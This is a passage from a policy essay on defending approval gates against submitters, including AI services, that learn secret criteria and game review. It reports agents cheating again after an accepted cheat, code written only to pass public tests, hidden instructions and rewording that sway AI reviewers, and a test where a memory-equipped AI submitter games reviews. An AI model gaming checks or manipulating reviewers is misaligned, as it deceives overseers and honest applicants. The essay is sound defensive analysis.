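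After a first unintended case, requiring the operator to fix the problem may do more good than a fine. The FDA's list of corrective steps would apply quite well here. The operator would search all filings by the same system for similar claims, find what in its instructions or memory led to them, remove it, and show the registry the results. Restarting the system may help. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 39% of fresh agents given written notes and 32% of agents with no such history. Notes can also pass the problem on to the restarted system, as the refund record did, so the operator has to read them.

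#### Making it pay to own up

Operators will often discover gaming before the registry does, and they need a reason to report it. Suppose one finds that its system gamed 20 approved filings, each worth *g*. At the registry's 1.6% chance of catching each, the chance that an auditor finds at least one is about 28%. If that exposes all 20 and brings a sanction of 61.5*g*, staying silent costs

0.28 × (20g + 61.5g) ≈ 22.5g

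on average. Reporting costs the 20 approvals, or 20*g*, plus whatever penalty remains. The operator therefore gains by reporting only if the registry reduces the sanction to less than about 2.5*g*, a cut of 96%. With a single gamed filing, the operator only breaks even if the registry waives the sanction completely.

These generous terms could tempt an operator to game the process and confess only when an audit looks likely. The registry can prevent most of this by accepting reports only before it announces an audit, cancelling the approvals in every case, and offering each operator the full reduction only once. It should also require a complete account of how the system produced the false claims, which may help the registry find the same fault in other operators' filings.

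## Measure the cost to honest applicants and keep secret rules accountable

All these defences withhold information or add work, which makes applying harder for honest applicants too. People who file only once are usually affected most, because they have no earlier verdicts to learn from.

Suppose the lender from the earlier examples keeps its $14,000 cut-off secret. Two people each have $12,000 in savings, so both would repay a loan. One applies through an AI service that has estimated the cut-off to within a few tens of dollars from 1,000 of the lender's verdicts. On the service's advice, the client pads the statement to just over $14,000. Padding sets the client back about 1 on the scale where a loan is worth 2, so the client still gains about 1.

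The other person applies alone and has to guess. If any guess between $10,000 and $18,000 is equally likely, there are four possible outcomes:

| Guess at the cut-off | What the applicant does | Result | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000–12,000 | Nothing, believing they qualify | Rejected | 0 |
| $12,000–14,000 | Pads too little | Rejected | −0.5 |
| $14,000–16,000 | Pads more than necessary | Approved | 0.5 |
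| $16,000–18,000 | Nothing, believing a loan is out of reach | Rejected | 0 |

This person has a one-in-four chance of a loan and on average gains nothing. If the lender published the cut-off, both applicants would get a loan and gain 1.

Ghalme and colleagues, who introduced the price of opacity, found a similar pattern in simulations using loan data from Prosper, a lending site. When applicants had seen the verdicts on only a few other people, the lender rejected about half of the deserving applicants it would have approved under a public rule. When applicants had seen 128 verdicts, some still changed their applications in seemingly arbitrary directions. With 1,024, most changed them in the right direction, but many fell just short of the approval threshold.

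The site's records also included a social network, so Ghalme and colleagues could follow individual users in a simulation. One user would have got a loan by filing truthfully. But the lender had rejected all but one of this user's contacts, which gave such a misleading picture of the lender's rule that the user changed the application and lost the loan. A real AI service would probably learn faster than these simulated applicants because it can choose what to file.

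### When secrecy widens the gap and when it narrows it

Secrecy can also make outcomes more equal. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) compares two groups that see the same imprecise version of a scoring rule. One group can change its applications more easily, perhaps because it can afford consultants.

In the simplest version of their model, each unit of a single feature adds *θ* points to the score. Applicants see *θ* plus random noise with variance *σ²*, and they take what they see at face value. Changing the feature by *d* units costs *ad²/2*, where *a* is larger for the disadvantaged group. An applicant's average gain from adapting is then

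(θ² − σ²) / 2a.

Without noise, the group with the smaller *a* gains more. The noise that secrecy adds shrinks this difference by making both groups worse off, and the difference reaches zero only when *σ* equals *θ*, where neither group gains anything. With more noise than that, both groups lose, and the advantaged group loses more because it spends more on useless changes.

Applicants who know that their information is unreliable give it less weight and avoid the worst losses. For them, the gap is often smallest when the gatekeeper reveals only part of the rule.

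These results assume that both groups get equally blurred information. A service with 1,000 verdicts has averaged out most of the noise, so *σ* is close to zero for its clients. If everyone has the same costs, the formula puts those clients ahead of first-time applicants by *σ²/2a*, and more secrecy only increases their lead. A gatekeeper should therefore ask whether someone who has filed 1,000 times would know more about the secret than someone who has never filed:

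| What the gatekeeper withholds | What 1,000 verdicts reveal | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed pass mark | Almost exactly where it is | Wider |
| Which requirements reviewers usually check | Which ones to neglect | Wider |
| Test samples that it picks after filing closes | Nothing about the next sample | None, or narrower |
| Which claims an auditor will verify | Nothing, if the choice is random | None, or narrower |
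| Weights that change completely every round | Only the old weights | Narrower, if rich applicants could exploit the new ones more cheaply |

### What stricter rules cost people who qualify

Raising the bar to allow for gaming has a cost even when everyone knows the rule. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call it the social burden, which is the average cost a qualified person would have to pay to be accepted:

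B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) | y = 1 ].

Here *y* = 1 means the person is qualified, and the minimum is over all features *x′* that the rule *f* accepts. A published $10,000 cut-off imposes no burden, but the lender misjudges 200 of its 1,000 applicants. With a $14,000 cut-off, the lender makes no mistakes, but 200 of the 500 qualified applicants have to pad their statements by an average of $2,000. The burden is 0.4, equivalent to a fifth of a loan per qualified applicant.

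Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. Whenever a gatekeeper becomes more accurate by adjusting its cut-off for gaming, the burden on qualified people rises. The proof assumes that applicants know the rule and respond to it perfectly, and that a bigger improvement in someone's apparent qualifications always takes more effort. In many cases, Milli and colleagues recommend a cut-off between the two extremes. After a natural disaster, for example, people who need aid may be unable to put much effort into proving it, but false claims use up money meant for them.

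Revealing only part of a rule can add to the burden. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) models applicants who want to be certain of approval, so they satisfy every rule the gatekeeper might be using. If the lender says only that its cut-off is between $13,500 and $14,500, cautious applicants aim for $14,500 and the burden rises from 0.4 to about 0.51. However, a gatekeeper allowed to keep its rule vague might also choose a more lenient one, so the burden doesn't always rise.

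#### Applicants with unequal costs

The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose half of the lender's applicants have no relatives to borrow from, so each $1,000 of padding costs them 1 instead of 0.5. They can profitably add just under $2,000, while the others can add almost $4,000. The ideal cut-off would be $12,000 for the first group and $14,000 for the second, but the lender has to use the same one for both:

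| Published cut-off | People who can borrow easily: wrongly approved | People who can't: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 50 | 0 |
| $13,000 | 25 | 25 |
| $14,000 | 0 | 50 |

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that any cut-off worth using makes only two kinds of mistake: it wrongly approves some people who can adapt easily and wrongly rejects some who can't.

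Two groups can face different burdens even when raising a score is equally hard for both. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A lender that raises its cut-off to prevent gaming therefore adds a greater burden for creditworthy Black applicants than for creditworthy white applicants.

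Hu and colleagues prove that subsidising the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off and benefit only the lender. Say the lender uses the $12,000 cut-off because it particularly wants to avoid wrongful rejections, then offers to pay half the cost of padding for people who can't borrow easily. Everyone can now add almost $4,000, so the lender raises the cut-off to $14,000 and makes no mistakes. But someone in the subsidised group who has $12,000 used to get a loan without any padding and now has to spend 1. The other group is worse off too.

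Subsidising real improvement works better. *To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) simulated lenders and other institutions that can tell rejected applicants how to qualify. Applicants shared this advice, and some used it to copy a successful profile instead of improving. As more people received advice, the share who improved fell and the share who copied rose. An institution that cares only about its own results therefore often withholds advice, and disadvantaged groups tend to suffer most. Help with the cost of improving, such as free financial classes, increased real improvement. Generous help also reduced the differences between groups, but modest help sometimes widened them, because only people who could already improve cheaply could use it.

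### False accusations by AI-text detectors

Some defences lead to false accusations against honest applicants. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The rate for the TOEFL essays fell to about 12% after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, so honest writers could have looked less suspicious by using AI.

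Detectors have improved a lot since then. NeurIPS cites audits that put the false-positive rate of Pangram, the detector it used on its 2026 position papers, below 0.1%. The clean result on the 159 papers from 2022 is still consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 2%. Those papers also predate ChatGPT, so they can't include any that people wrote themselves and then had a chatbot translate. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of all applicants could still wrongly flag 1% of second-language writers if they make up a twentieth of the total. A gatekeeper should measure the rate separately for such groups before relying on a detector.

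NeurIPS set a lower threshold for authors who denied using AI because it wanted to catch false declarations. But this also meant that an honest author whom the detector wrongly flagged at 60% would have done better to claim some AI use.

### Racial differences in US tax audits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows that a confidential rule can affect groups very differently even when the institution doesn't know who belongs to which group. The study covered about 148 million US tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, and checked the method on taxpayers whose self-reported race appeared in other records. They estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone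 else.

Most of the estimated disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for workers with low and moderate incomes. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* attributes 78% of the disparity to higher audit rates for Black claimants than for other claimants, and about 14% to Black taxpayers being more likely to claim the credit, which attracts more audits. The remaining 8% came from differences among people who didn't claim it.

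Black claimants hadn't underpaid more overall, and Elzayn and colleagues found the disparity even among claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax. To find the cause, they used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate other ways of selecting returns. If the IRS had looked for the largest total underpayments, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others. The disparity appeared when the researchers simulated looking only for overclaimed credits, as the IRS's main EITC audit programme was designed to do. The largest underpayments came mostly from people who hid business income, and these people were disproportionately not Black. But auditing them costs more, while the IRS can check many credit claims cheaply by post.

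Being selected for an audit can hurt honest claimants too. The IRS typically holds back the refund during the audit, and people who don't answer its letters generally lose the benefit they claimed.

In September 2023, Werfel (2023), then the IRS commissioner, told Congress that the agency's own work had confirmed the general findings. He said the IRS would substantially reduce postal audits of the EITC and several other credits, had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and was testing two other ways of selecting cases.

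The effect remains unclear. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), confirmed that the IRS had cut these audits and developed two new selection models, but the agency had no results yet. The IRS agreed to check the demographics of its audits every year and to keep a log of changes. It then lost tens of thousands of staff. It opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, according to Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. Any later change in the disparity could come from the drop in audits rather than the new models.

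An institution can make the same mistake when it chooses which submissions to examine more closely. If the example registry flags applications for missing paperwork because that is easy to check, it will mostly flag small companies without a compliance department, even if large operators commit the more harmful fraud.

### Whether to treat human and AI submitters differently

Institutions can respond to unequal knowledge by setting stricter rules for AI submitters. One reason to do so, according to the NeurIPS organisers, is that AI-written text leaves reviewers to work out whether a person has verified it. The organisers also admitted that they often can't tell authors who use AI heavily but responsibly from those who break the rule.

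A ban also affects people who couldn't otherwise apply, such as a researcher who writes poorly in English, a blind applicant facing an inaccessible form, or a two-person company that can't afford a consultant. An example from Milli and colleagues suggests that AI can make decisions fairer for some of them. Grammatical errors in a job application may be a sign of carelessness in a native speaker, but non-native speakers make them for another reason, so a rule that counts errors underrates non-native speakers who are equally good candidates. A chatbot that corrects their grammar removes this misleading sign.

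Treating submitters differently based on what they do makes more sense than doing so based on whether they are human. Someone who uses AI to write one application from their own facts has no more inside knowledge than any other first-time applicant. A service that pools verdicts from 300 clients has a great deal, as does a human consultancy with the same files. The registry could apply the same standard to every submission, require a named person to answer for each one, and reserve extra conditions, such as disclosing related filings, for anyone who prepares more than 20 a year. In some countries, disability law may require an exception to any ban on AI assistance.

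The registry could also reduce the service's advantage by offering everyone a free tool that checks drafts against the published requirements and explains what is missing. The tool is safe if it uses only public criteria, because even unlimited checks then reveal nothing new. The IRS planned something similar when Werfel promised to alert taxpayers to possible errors early so they could correct them without an audit.

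### How to commit to a secret rule and later prove that you followed it

Applicants who can't see a rule also can't tell whether the gatekeeper changed it to reject them. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, describe how cryptography can provide what they call procedural regularity. This means that an institution applies the same procedure to everyone and hasn't designed it to disadvantage a particular person. At the registry, it could work like this:

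1. Before the round opens, the registry writes its secret rule as a program, such as one that flags any submission with a detector score of 80% or more. It adds a long random number to the program and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the two together, like the one for the audit draw.
2. When a submission arrives, the registry gives the applicant a fingerprint of the file. It later does the same for any score that the rule will use.
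3. The registry runs the program and sends the result with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the sealed program produces this result from the sealed data without revealing the program.
4. The applicant checks the proof with free software, or asks someone else to. If the registry used a 75% threshold for this applicant alone, it can't produce a valid proof.

Cryptographers call such a fingerprint a commitment. The random number keeps the rule secret. Without it, anyone who guessed the form of the program could compute its fingerprint at every threshold from 1% to 100% and see which one matched the registry's. The registry should publish a single fingerprint for each round where everyone can see it. Otherwise it could show different fingerprints to different applicants, or publish 50 and later pick whichever suited it.

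A simple game shows how a zero-knowledge proof works. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours, without revealing which is red. Your friend hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You then say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 rounds of correct answers, your friend is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red. Proofs about computer programs use mathematical challenges instead of balls.

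#### What a proof leaves unprotected

A proof can't show that the rule is fair. The IRS could have proved that it applied one race-blind rule to every return, and the disparity would have been just as large. A proof also can't show that the inputs are right. If a reviewer enters 64 points instead of 74, the registry can still prove that 64 is below the pass mark.

Human judgement can't go into the program either, so in most approval processes the proof would cover only the steps around it, such as how the registry combines reviewers' scores or triggers an extra check. A proof for a simple formula takes little computing, but for a large AI reviewer, producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the verdict.

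Committing early also makes mistakes harder to fix. At NeurIPS, the switch to shorter passages cut the share of position papers scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%. If the organisers had committed to the standard settings and a 90% threshold beforehand, they would have had to reject 42.7% of the papers or publicly break the commitment. A gatekeeper should test a rule on the previous year's submissions before committing to it. It should also say in advance who may change the rule during a round, and publish a new fingerprint with the date and reason if the rule changes.

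### Publish the sealed criteria after the round

A simpler version needs no zero-knowledge proofs. The registry publishes the fingerprint before the round, then reveals the rule and the random number after making all its decisions. Anyone can then check that the rule matches the fingerprint, and applicants can apply the rule to their own files. Most gatekeepers could do this in an afternoon with free software.

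Publishing a rule ends its secrecy, so publication works best for criteria that the gatekeeper would replace anyway, such as this year's test samples. If the rule stays in use, publishing it helps first-time applicants more than it helps an AI service that had already worked out most of it. Publication also reveals the rule to submitters who hadn't worked it out, so the registry has to decide whether the rule still works when everyone knows it.

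Until the round ends, a wrongly rejected applicant can't tell what went wrong. The registry should therefore start the time limit for appeals when it reveals the criteria instead of when it sends the decision.

### Give an independent inspector full access

Some criteria, such as the signs that trigger a fraud check, have to stay secret for years, but an inspector can still look for unfair effects that no proof would reveal. In the work on tax audits, for example, the IRS shared information about its confidential selection methods with members of Elzayn's team, who could publish the disparity but not the details that would help taxpayers avoid an audit. The team also needed individual tax records and a large random sample of audits.

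An inspector at the registry should likewise be able to run the real rule on real submissions, look at both rejected and approved ones, and change one detail at a time to see whether the result changes. The registry may ask the inspector to withhold a detail that would help someone game the process, but it shouldn't be able to block the conclusions.

Inspectors can also push an institution in the wrong direction. Treasury's Audit Disparities Subcommittee (2024), an advisory group, notes that the inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and Congress pressed the IRS to audit more people who claimed the EITC, in response to reports on improper payments that had highlighted the credit. An inspector who counts only the fraud that gets through will tend to recommend stricter checks, so the inspector's job description should also cover wrongful rejections.

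Outsiders can't fully check an inspector's work, and the public often can't see much of what is being inspected. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS, of which 65 were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt from it as research. Inspectors can grow too close to the staff they inspect, so they should have a fixed term and a budget that the registry doesn't control. An operator might also try to bribe them because they know every secret.

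### Let someone new hear the appeal

An inspector looks for patterns and may never see a particular applicant's case, so the applicant also needs an appeal to someone who had no part in the first decision. NeurIPS fell short of this, which was understandable for a volunteer conference with a tight schedule. The team that reviewed the authors' evidence had also set the thresholds and had just concluded that those papers were probably in breach.

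The new reviewer should be able to see the secret criteria even if the applicant can't. The reviewer can then check whether the registry applied them correctly and explain the decision to the applicant as fully as secrecy and the legal duties to give reasons allow. The reviewer should also have the power to say that a criterion itself is wrong. Otherwise an honest applicant who is wrongly flagged by a badly designed fraud check will lose every appeal, because the registry did follow its rule.

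Appeals correct mistakes only for applicants who file them. Suppose the registry rejects 5,000 submissions a year, 250 applicants appeal, and 30% of them succeed. The registry corrects 75 mistakes, but if 10% of the other 4,750 rejections were also wrong, another 475 applicants lose an approval they deserved. People who apply once may not know that they can appeal, while an AI service can contest every rejection at almost no cost. The appeal form should therefore be short, and the registry should regularly mix a random sample of rejections that nobody appealed into the appeal reviewers' cases without telling them which ones they are.

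### What to measure

The registry can't tell whether its defences hurt honest applicants unless it keeps separate figures for those who file once and those who file often. These are the most useful ones:

| Measure | Possible warning sign | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate of first-time applicants, compared with frequent ones | The gap widens after the registry makes a rule secret | Frequent applicants have better products |
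| Share of appeals that succeed, and the same for the random sample of other rejections | Many unappealed rejections turn out to be wrong | Appeal reviewers are more lenient than the others |
| Median time to a decision, and the time within which 90% of applicants get one | First-time applicants wait much longer | They leave out more documents |
| Approval rate by number of earlier attempts | It rises although the product stays the same | Applicants describe the same product more clearly |
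| Qualified people who never apply | Few small companies file at all | They don't need approval |

A higher approval rate for frequent applicants is fair if their submissions are better. To check whether they are, the registry can have new reviewers judge a random sample of submissions from frequent and first-time applicants. These reviewers would not see names or earlier verdicts, and would check all 12 requirements instead of the usual few. If ordinary review had approved 90% of the submissions they judge good from frequent applicants, but only 75% of those from first-time applicants, the difference probably comes from knowing the process.

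Linked accounts can distort this comparison, because the operator's successes make first-time applicants seem to be doing well. The registry should group filings by whoever prepared them before it calculates anything.

Approval rates by attempt number are also easy to misread, because applicants who try a fourth time differ from those who stop after one rejection. For submissions that passed on the fourth attempt, the registry can give new reviewers the first and last versions in random order. If they find the last version better on the facts, the applicant improved the submission. If they find both equally weak, either the applicant learned what reviewers like or a lenient reviewer happened to get the last version.

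Decision records don't include people who gave up before applying. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) measures the harm of a rule as the share of qualified candidates who don't apply. In some of its simulations, nobody applied under a rule trained without considering who would apply. The registry could ask a sample of small companies in its field whether they considered applying and what put them off.

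Small samples can mislead here too. With 200 first-time and 200 frequent applicants, approval rates of 40% and 50% are barely distinguishable, because the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points. The registry should look at several years of data before concluding that a gap has opened or closed. It can safely publish the figures each year, because submitters can learn almost nothing from averages over thousands of filings about how to get their next one approved.

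## Combine the defences and test them before relying on them

Some defences work better together, and others undermine each other. Verdicts without reasons slow a submitter's learning, but an honest applicant to the example registry with one unknown fault then needs an average of 6.5 filings to find it. Free refiling would increase the registry's workload, while a limit of six filings a year could make that applicant wait more than a year for approval. A gatekeeper that limits attempts should therefore give reasons, which are safer to give under a limit because the submitter has few chances to experiment with them.

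A cap also determines how long a secret lasts. It takes 8 to 11 verdicts to work out which three of the 12 requirements reviewers check:

| Limit on filings | Time to find the three requirements |
|---|---|
| None, for an operator who files ten times a week | About a week |
| Two a month for each operator | Four to six months |
| Six a year for each operator | 16 to 22 months |
| Two a month for each account, for an operator with 300 accounts | About a week |

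If the registry changes its reviewers' focus every four months, an operator limited to two filings a month learns so slowly that it has hardly any time to use what it learned before the next change, while an operator with 300 accounts learns fast enough to have nearly the whole four months.

Audits reduce the need for secrecy. In the earlier example, an operator saved $50 per filing by neglecting the other nine requirements. With a 10% audit rate and 80% detection, a sanction of $575 is enough to make this neglect unprofitable, compared with $3,075 at a 2% audit rate. An operator deterred this way gains little from knowing which requirements reviewers usually skip.

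Strict standards and free refiling work against each other. In *Science Utopia?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated communities of AI researchers who remember past reviews and can resubmit rejected papers. Resubmission raised the load from about two reviews per active reviewer to 6.64. Stricter acceptance standards increased review work by another 14%, because rejected papers came back in later rounds.

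Using several reviews for one careful decision is better than spreading them over several attempts. The registry's weak submission gets through about half the time if it has three attempts with a new reviewer each time, but only about a tenth of the time if three reviewers decide a single attempt by majority. A good submission still passes that vote 97% of the time. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that extra reviews per paper improve quality more when a conference tightly limits attempts. But in their model a limit doesn't discourage weak papers, because an author who knows the paper's quality and would have submitted it without the limit still submits it, though fewer times.

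Random assignment loses most of its value if reviewers can choose what they review. Li and colleagues simulated conferences in which 20 reviewers in a pool of 10,000 agreed to give each other's papers top scores. Under random assignment, the conference accepted 0.243% of their papers. When it granted 30% of their requests to review each other, it accepted 71%.

### Flooding a gate that accepts a fixed share

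Some gates accept roughly the same share of submissions every year. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, point out that someone could exploit this by filing large numbers of worthless papers that they expect the conference to reject. If a conference accepts a share *α* of everything, and receives *Nₕ* real papers and *Nₐ* worthless ones, the acceptance rate for real papers becomes about

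α(1 + Nₐ / Nₕ).

A conference that accepts 25% of 1,000 real papers takes 250. If someone adds 200 worthless papers and the conference still accepts 25% of submissions, it takes 300, nearly all of them real, and the acceptance rate for real papers rises to 30%. By Shan and colleagues' figures, generating and filing 200 papers could cost less than $700. Acceptance rates are stable at some conferences. At NeurIPS, the rate averaged 25.5% from 2021 to 2025, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point.

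The attack would help the attacker less than it seems, because the 50 extra places go to whoever was just below the acceptance line. Someone with ten typical papers would gain half an acceptance on average, though a business that sells hundreds of borderline papers would gain more. Shan and colleagues tested only whether software could register and file a paper. They used one submission, which they promptly withdrew, and they don't report that anyone has carried out the attack. The immediate harm would be to reviewers, who would have 200 more papers to read.

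The best remedy is to set the number of acceptances, or a range, before submissions open. Worthless submissions then can't create extra places, although the conference may have to reject good work in a strong year. Shan and colleagues also suggest fees, verified identities and quotas. They warn against relying on a fixed screening step, because submitters would learn to pass it.

A funder's budget already limits its awards, but extra submissions can still enlarge any category defined as a share of applications. Under NIH's proposal, the top 25% of applications would be "most competitive", so adding 20 worthless applications to 100 real ones would expand that category from 25 applications to 30.

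### Why an AI reviewer shouldn't decide alone

If an institution uses software for the first review of mass filings, submitters may be able to sway it with superficial rewording. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, found that such rewording is often enough to change an AI reviewer's judgement. They reworded only the abstracts of 80 papers that conferences had rejected. Scores rose significantly for about 38% of the papers. Among those, the average rise was 1.31 points on a ten-point scale with one AI reviewer and 0.88 with another.

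Averaged over all the papers, that is roughly a third to half a point. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar average gain of 0.45 when AI rewrote whole papers without new experiments. The effect was less common in a small sample of 20 published journal papers, where scores rose significantly for 20% with one reviewer and 5% with the other. Some successes may be luck, since the 38% counts the best of three rewordings.

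The result matters most to gatekeepers that use software to screen out the weakest filings. Rewording worked on more than half of the papers the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, but on fewer than 30% of borderline ones. Such a screen would let through weak papers from authors who optimised their wording and stop equally weak or better ones from authors who didn't.

Hiding which model reviews submissions helps only partly, because the gains from targeting one model often carried over to others. A second AI reviewer isn't much of an independent check either. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers' scores, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. Software can safely look for missing documents or suggest questions, but a person should judge quality.

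### Packages for three gates

The right combination depends on how often people file, how well the gatekeeper knows them and what a wrong approval would do:

| | Research funder | Open software project | Safety licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Full written reasons, no exact score | A short reply naming the broken rule | Every deficiency, and what evidence would resolve it |
| Published criteria | All | All, except a few tests | All, except fraud signals |
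| Reviewers | Random within each field | Volunteers, with a second one for risky changes | Random, with a new reviewer for appeals |
| Limit | A few applications a year per investigator | One open proposal until the first is accepted | No cap, but no new review of undeclared repeats |
| Audit | Winners, before most of the money is paid | Random accepted changes | 10% of approvals, before the licence takes effect |
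| Penalty | A bar on the investigator | Loss of trusted status | Suspension of the company and review of its other licences |

#### A research funder

Applicants expect a funder to explain its decisions, and they need the explanation because each attempt can take months. An investigator who submits a few applications a year can't probe the reviewers much, so sending full critiques is a reasonable risk. The exact score mainly helps someone comparing many applications, so the funder can share it only with inspectors. A grant consultancy can still pool critiques from hundreds of clients, so the funder should ask on the form who prepared each application.

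The cap also protects other applicants. In a simulation by Jin and colleagues, doubling the number of papers allowed per project increased accepted papers by 63–69%. But with a fixed amount of grant money, the share of the original researchers still active after ten years fell from 39% to 24%. The simulated researchers dropped out when their budgets ran out, so a real funder shouldn't expect the same numbers.

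A funder that audits winners before paying most of the money can withhold payment instead of having to collect a fine. It should ask winners for the code and logs behind their preliminary results. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which this kind of material raised auditors' accuracy from 55% to 82%. An audit can't show whether the research is important, so persuasive writing would remain an advantage. A lottery among applications that reviewers can't reliably separate would reduce that advantage.

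#### An open software project

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for proposed changes that maintainers had labelled as low-quality AI output. They found 1,786 in 76 projects, and the monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. These came from 1,074 accounts, with a median of one each, so a cap on submissions per account would have stopped few of them. Maintainers closed or labelled most without giving a reason. Since most of these accounts appear only once, this probably led to little resubmission by people who didn't know what was wrong, but honest beginners learned nothing from it.

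A better first step is to have contributors agree on a change with the maintainers before sending any code, as the Ghostty project asks them to do, according to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026). A maintainer can often tell from a two-sentence description whether a change belongs in the project, without reading the thousand lines of code an AI system can write in minutes. Automated tests can then check whether the code works. The project should keep a few tests private and add new ones regularly, because an agent could write code that passes the public tests and does little else.

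PocketBase went further and temporarily accepted changes only from existing collaborators, as *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) reports. This protects volunteers but cuts off people who might later join them, a tradeoff that *You can contribute if you* (2026) also describes. Leaving some small tasks open to beginners without prior agreement would still let newcomers start contributing. A ban on AI would be hard to enforce and isn't the norm. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 leading projects. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI assistance.

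Accepted work shouldn't earn a contributor permanent trust. A patient operator could make ten useful changes and then hide something harmful in the eleventh, so the random checks must include established contributors. Volunteers can't audit much, so they should concentrate on code that handles passwords, updates or other people's data.

#### A safety licence

Undercover GAO investigators once obtained a genuine licence for radioactive materials in the name of a company that existed only on paper. As GAO's *Nuclear Security* describes, they left their office only to handle mail and found everything they needed, apart from a training course, on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) website.

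In a later test, GAO set up three fictitious companies and rented empty premises for them. Two failed to get a licence, but the third got one and then got sellers to commit to supplying a more dangerous quantity of material than the licence allowed, though GAO never took delivery. The company exceeded the limit by using an altered copy of the licence to place a second order, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*.

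The criteria for a safety licence should still be public, because honest companies need to know how to be safe. But the registry should check the facts by visiting new companies before approving them, and sellers should confirm each licence with the registry instead of trusting a copy.

The registry may not be legally allowed to cap applications, and a company may have many products. It can instead return its earlier decision when someone refiles the same application without declaring what has changed. Since the registry must give reasons for its decisions anyway, it should put its effort into audits rather than secrecy.

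If each reviewer works 1,750 hours a year and handles 500 filings, ordinary review takes 3.5 hours per filing and 35,000 hours in total. The rest of the package might cost this much:

| Task | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Visit new companies | 1,000 × 2 hours | 2,000 |
| Audit 10% of approvals | 500 × 10 hours | 5,000 |
| Repeat a fifth of the audits | 100 × 10 hours | 1,000 |
| Follow up signs of probing | 585 comparisons, 131 conversations and 75 identity checks, at 1 hour each | 791 |
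| Hear appeals and recheck some other rejections | 350 × 2 reviewers × 3.5 hours | 2,450 |
| Test the package each year | See below | 1,450 |
| Total | | 12,691 |

The registry already spends 2,000 hours on audits, so it needs about 10,700 more. That is the work of six extra staff, or a little over an hour per filing. Assigning three reviewers to every filing would take another 70,000 hours, so the package relies on audits instead.

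If each gamed approval does as much harm as losing 250 staff hours, as assumed earlier, the package is worthwhile if it prevents 43 a year. The estimate from the earlier audit example was about 190 gamed approvals a year, with a wide margin of error. The extra audits would catch only about nine more of these, so most of the benefit has to come from deterrence. At a 10% audit rate, a sanction of 11.5 times the gain is enough to deter gaming, and losing its other licences could cost a company that much. The audits would also wrongly find fraud at about five honest companies a year, so the registry should repeat any audit that finds fraud before suspending the company.

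### Replay past decisions, then simulate a submitter

A gatekeeper can first apply the new rules to last year's filings. This takes little effort and shows how many honest applicants a cap would have turned away and how many filings a test for probing would have flagged. It doesn't show whether the rules stop gaming, because last year's applicants were responding to last year's rules. Wang and colleagues describe a defence that detected many fixed hidden instructions to AI reviewers but became less effective once attackers could adapt to it.

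The next step is to let an AI submitter with persistent memory file against a copy of the gate, with real reviewers and the usual decision letters:

1. Staff assemble files on 200 past products whose facts earlier audits have established. Each file lists improvements that the submitter can buy from a fixed budget, such as another safety test, so that it has an honest way to do better.
2. The submitter files for 100 of the products, one after another, and remembers every verdict.
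3. Staff freeze its memory. The submitter then prepares filings for the other 100 products twice, once with the memory and once without it. Reviewers judge them without knowing which is which.
4. Other staff check these 200 filings against the known facts and all 12 requirements.

The 300 reviews take 1,050 hours, and the final checks take 400 hours, at two hours each. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) also freezes an agent's memory before testing it on new tasks, so that the agent can't learn from the test.

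The results could look like this:

| Submitter | Approved | Sound on the full check |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 40 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| With memory, if it learned to improve | 65 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| With memory, if it learned to game the review | 65 of 100 | 39 of 100 |

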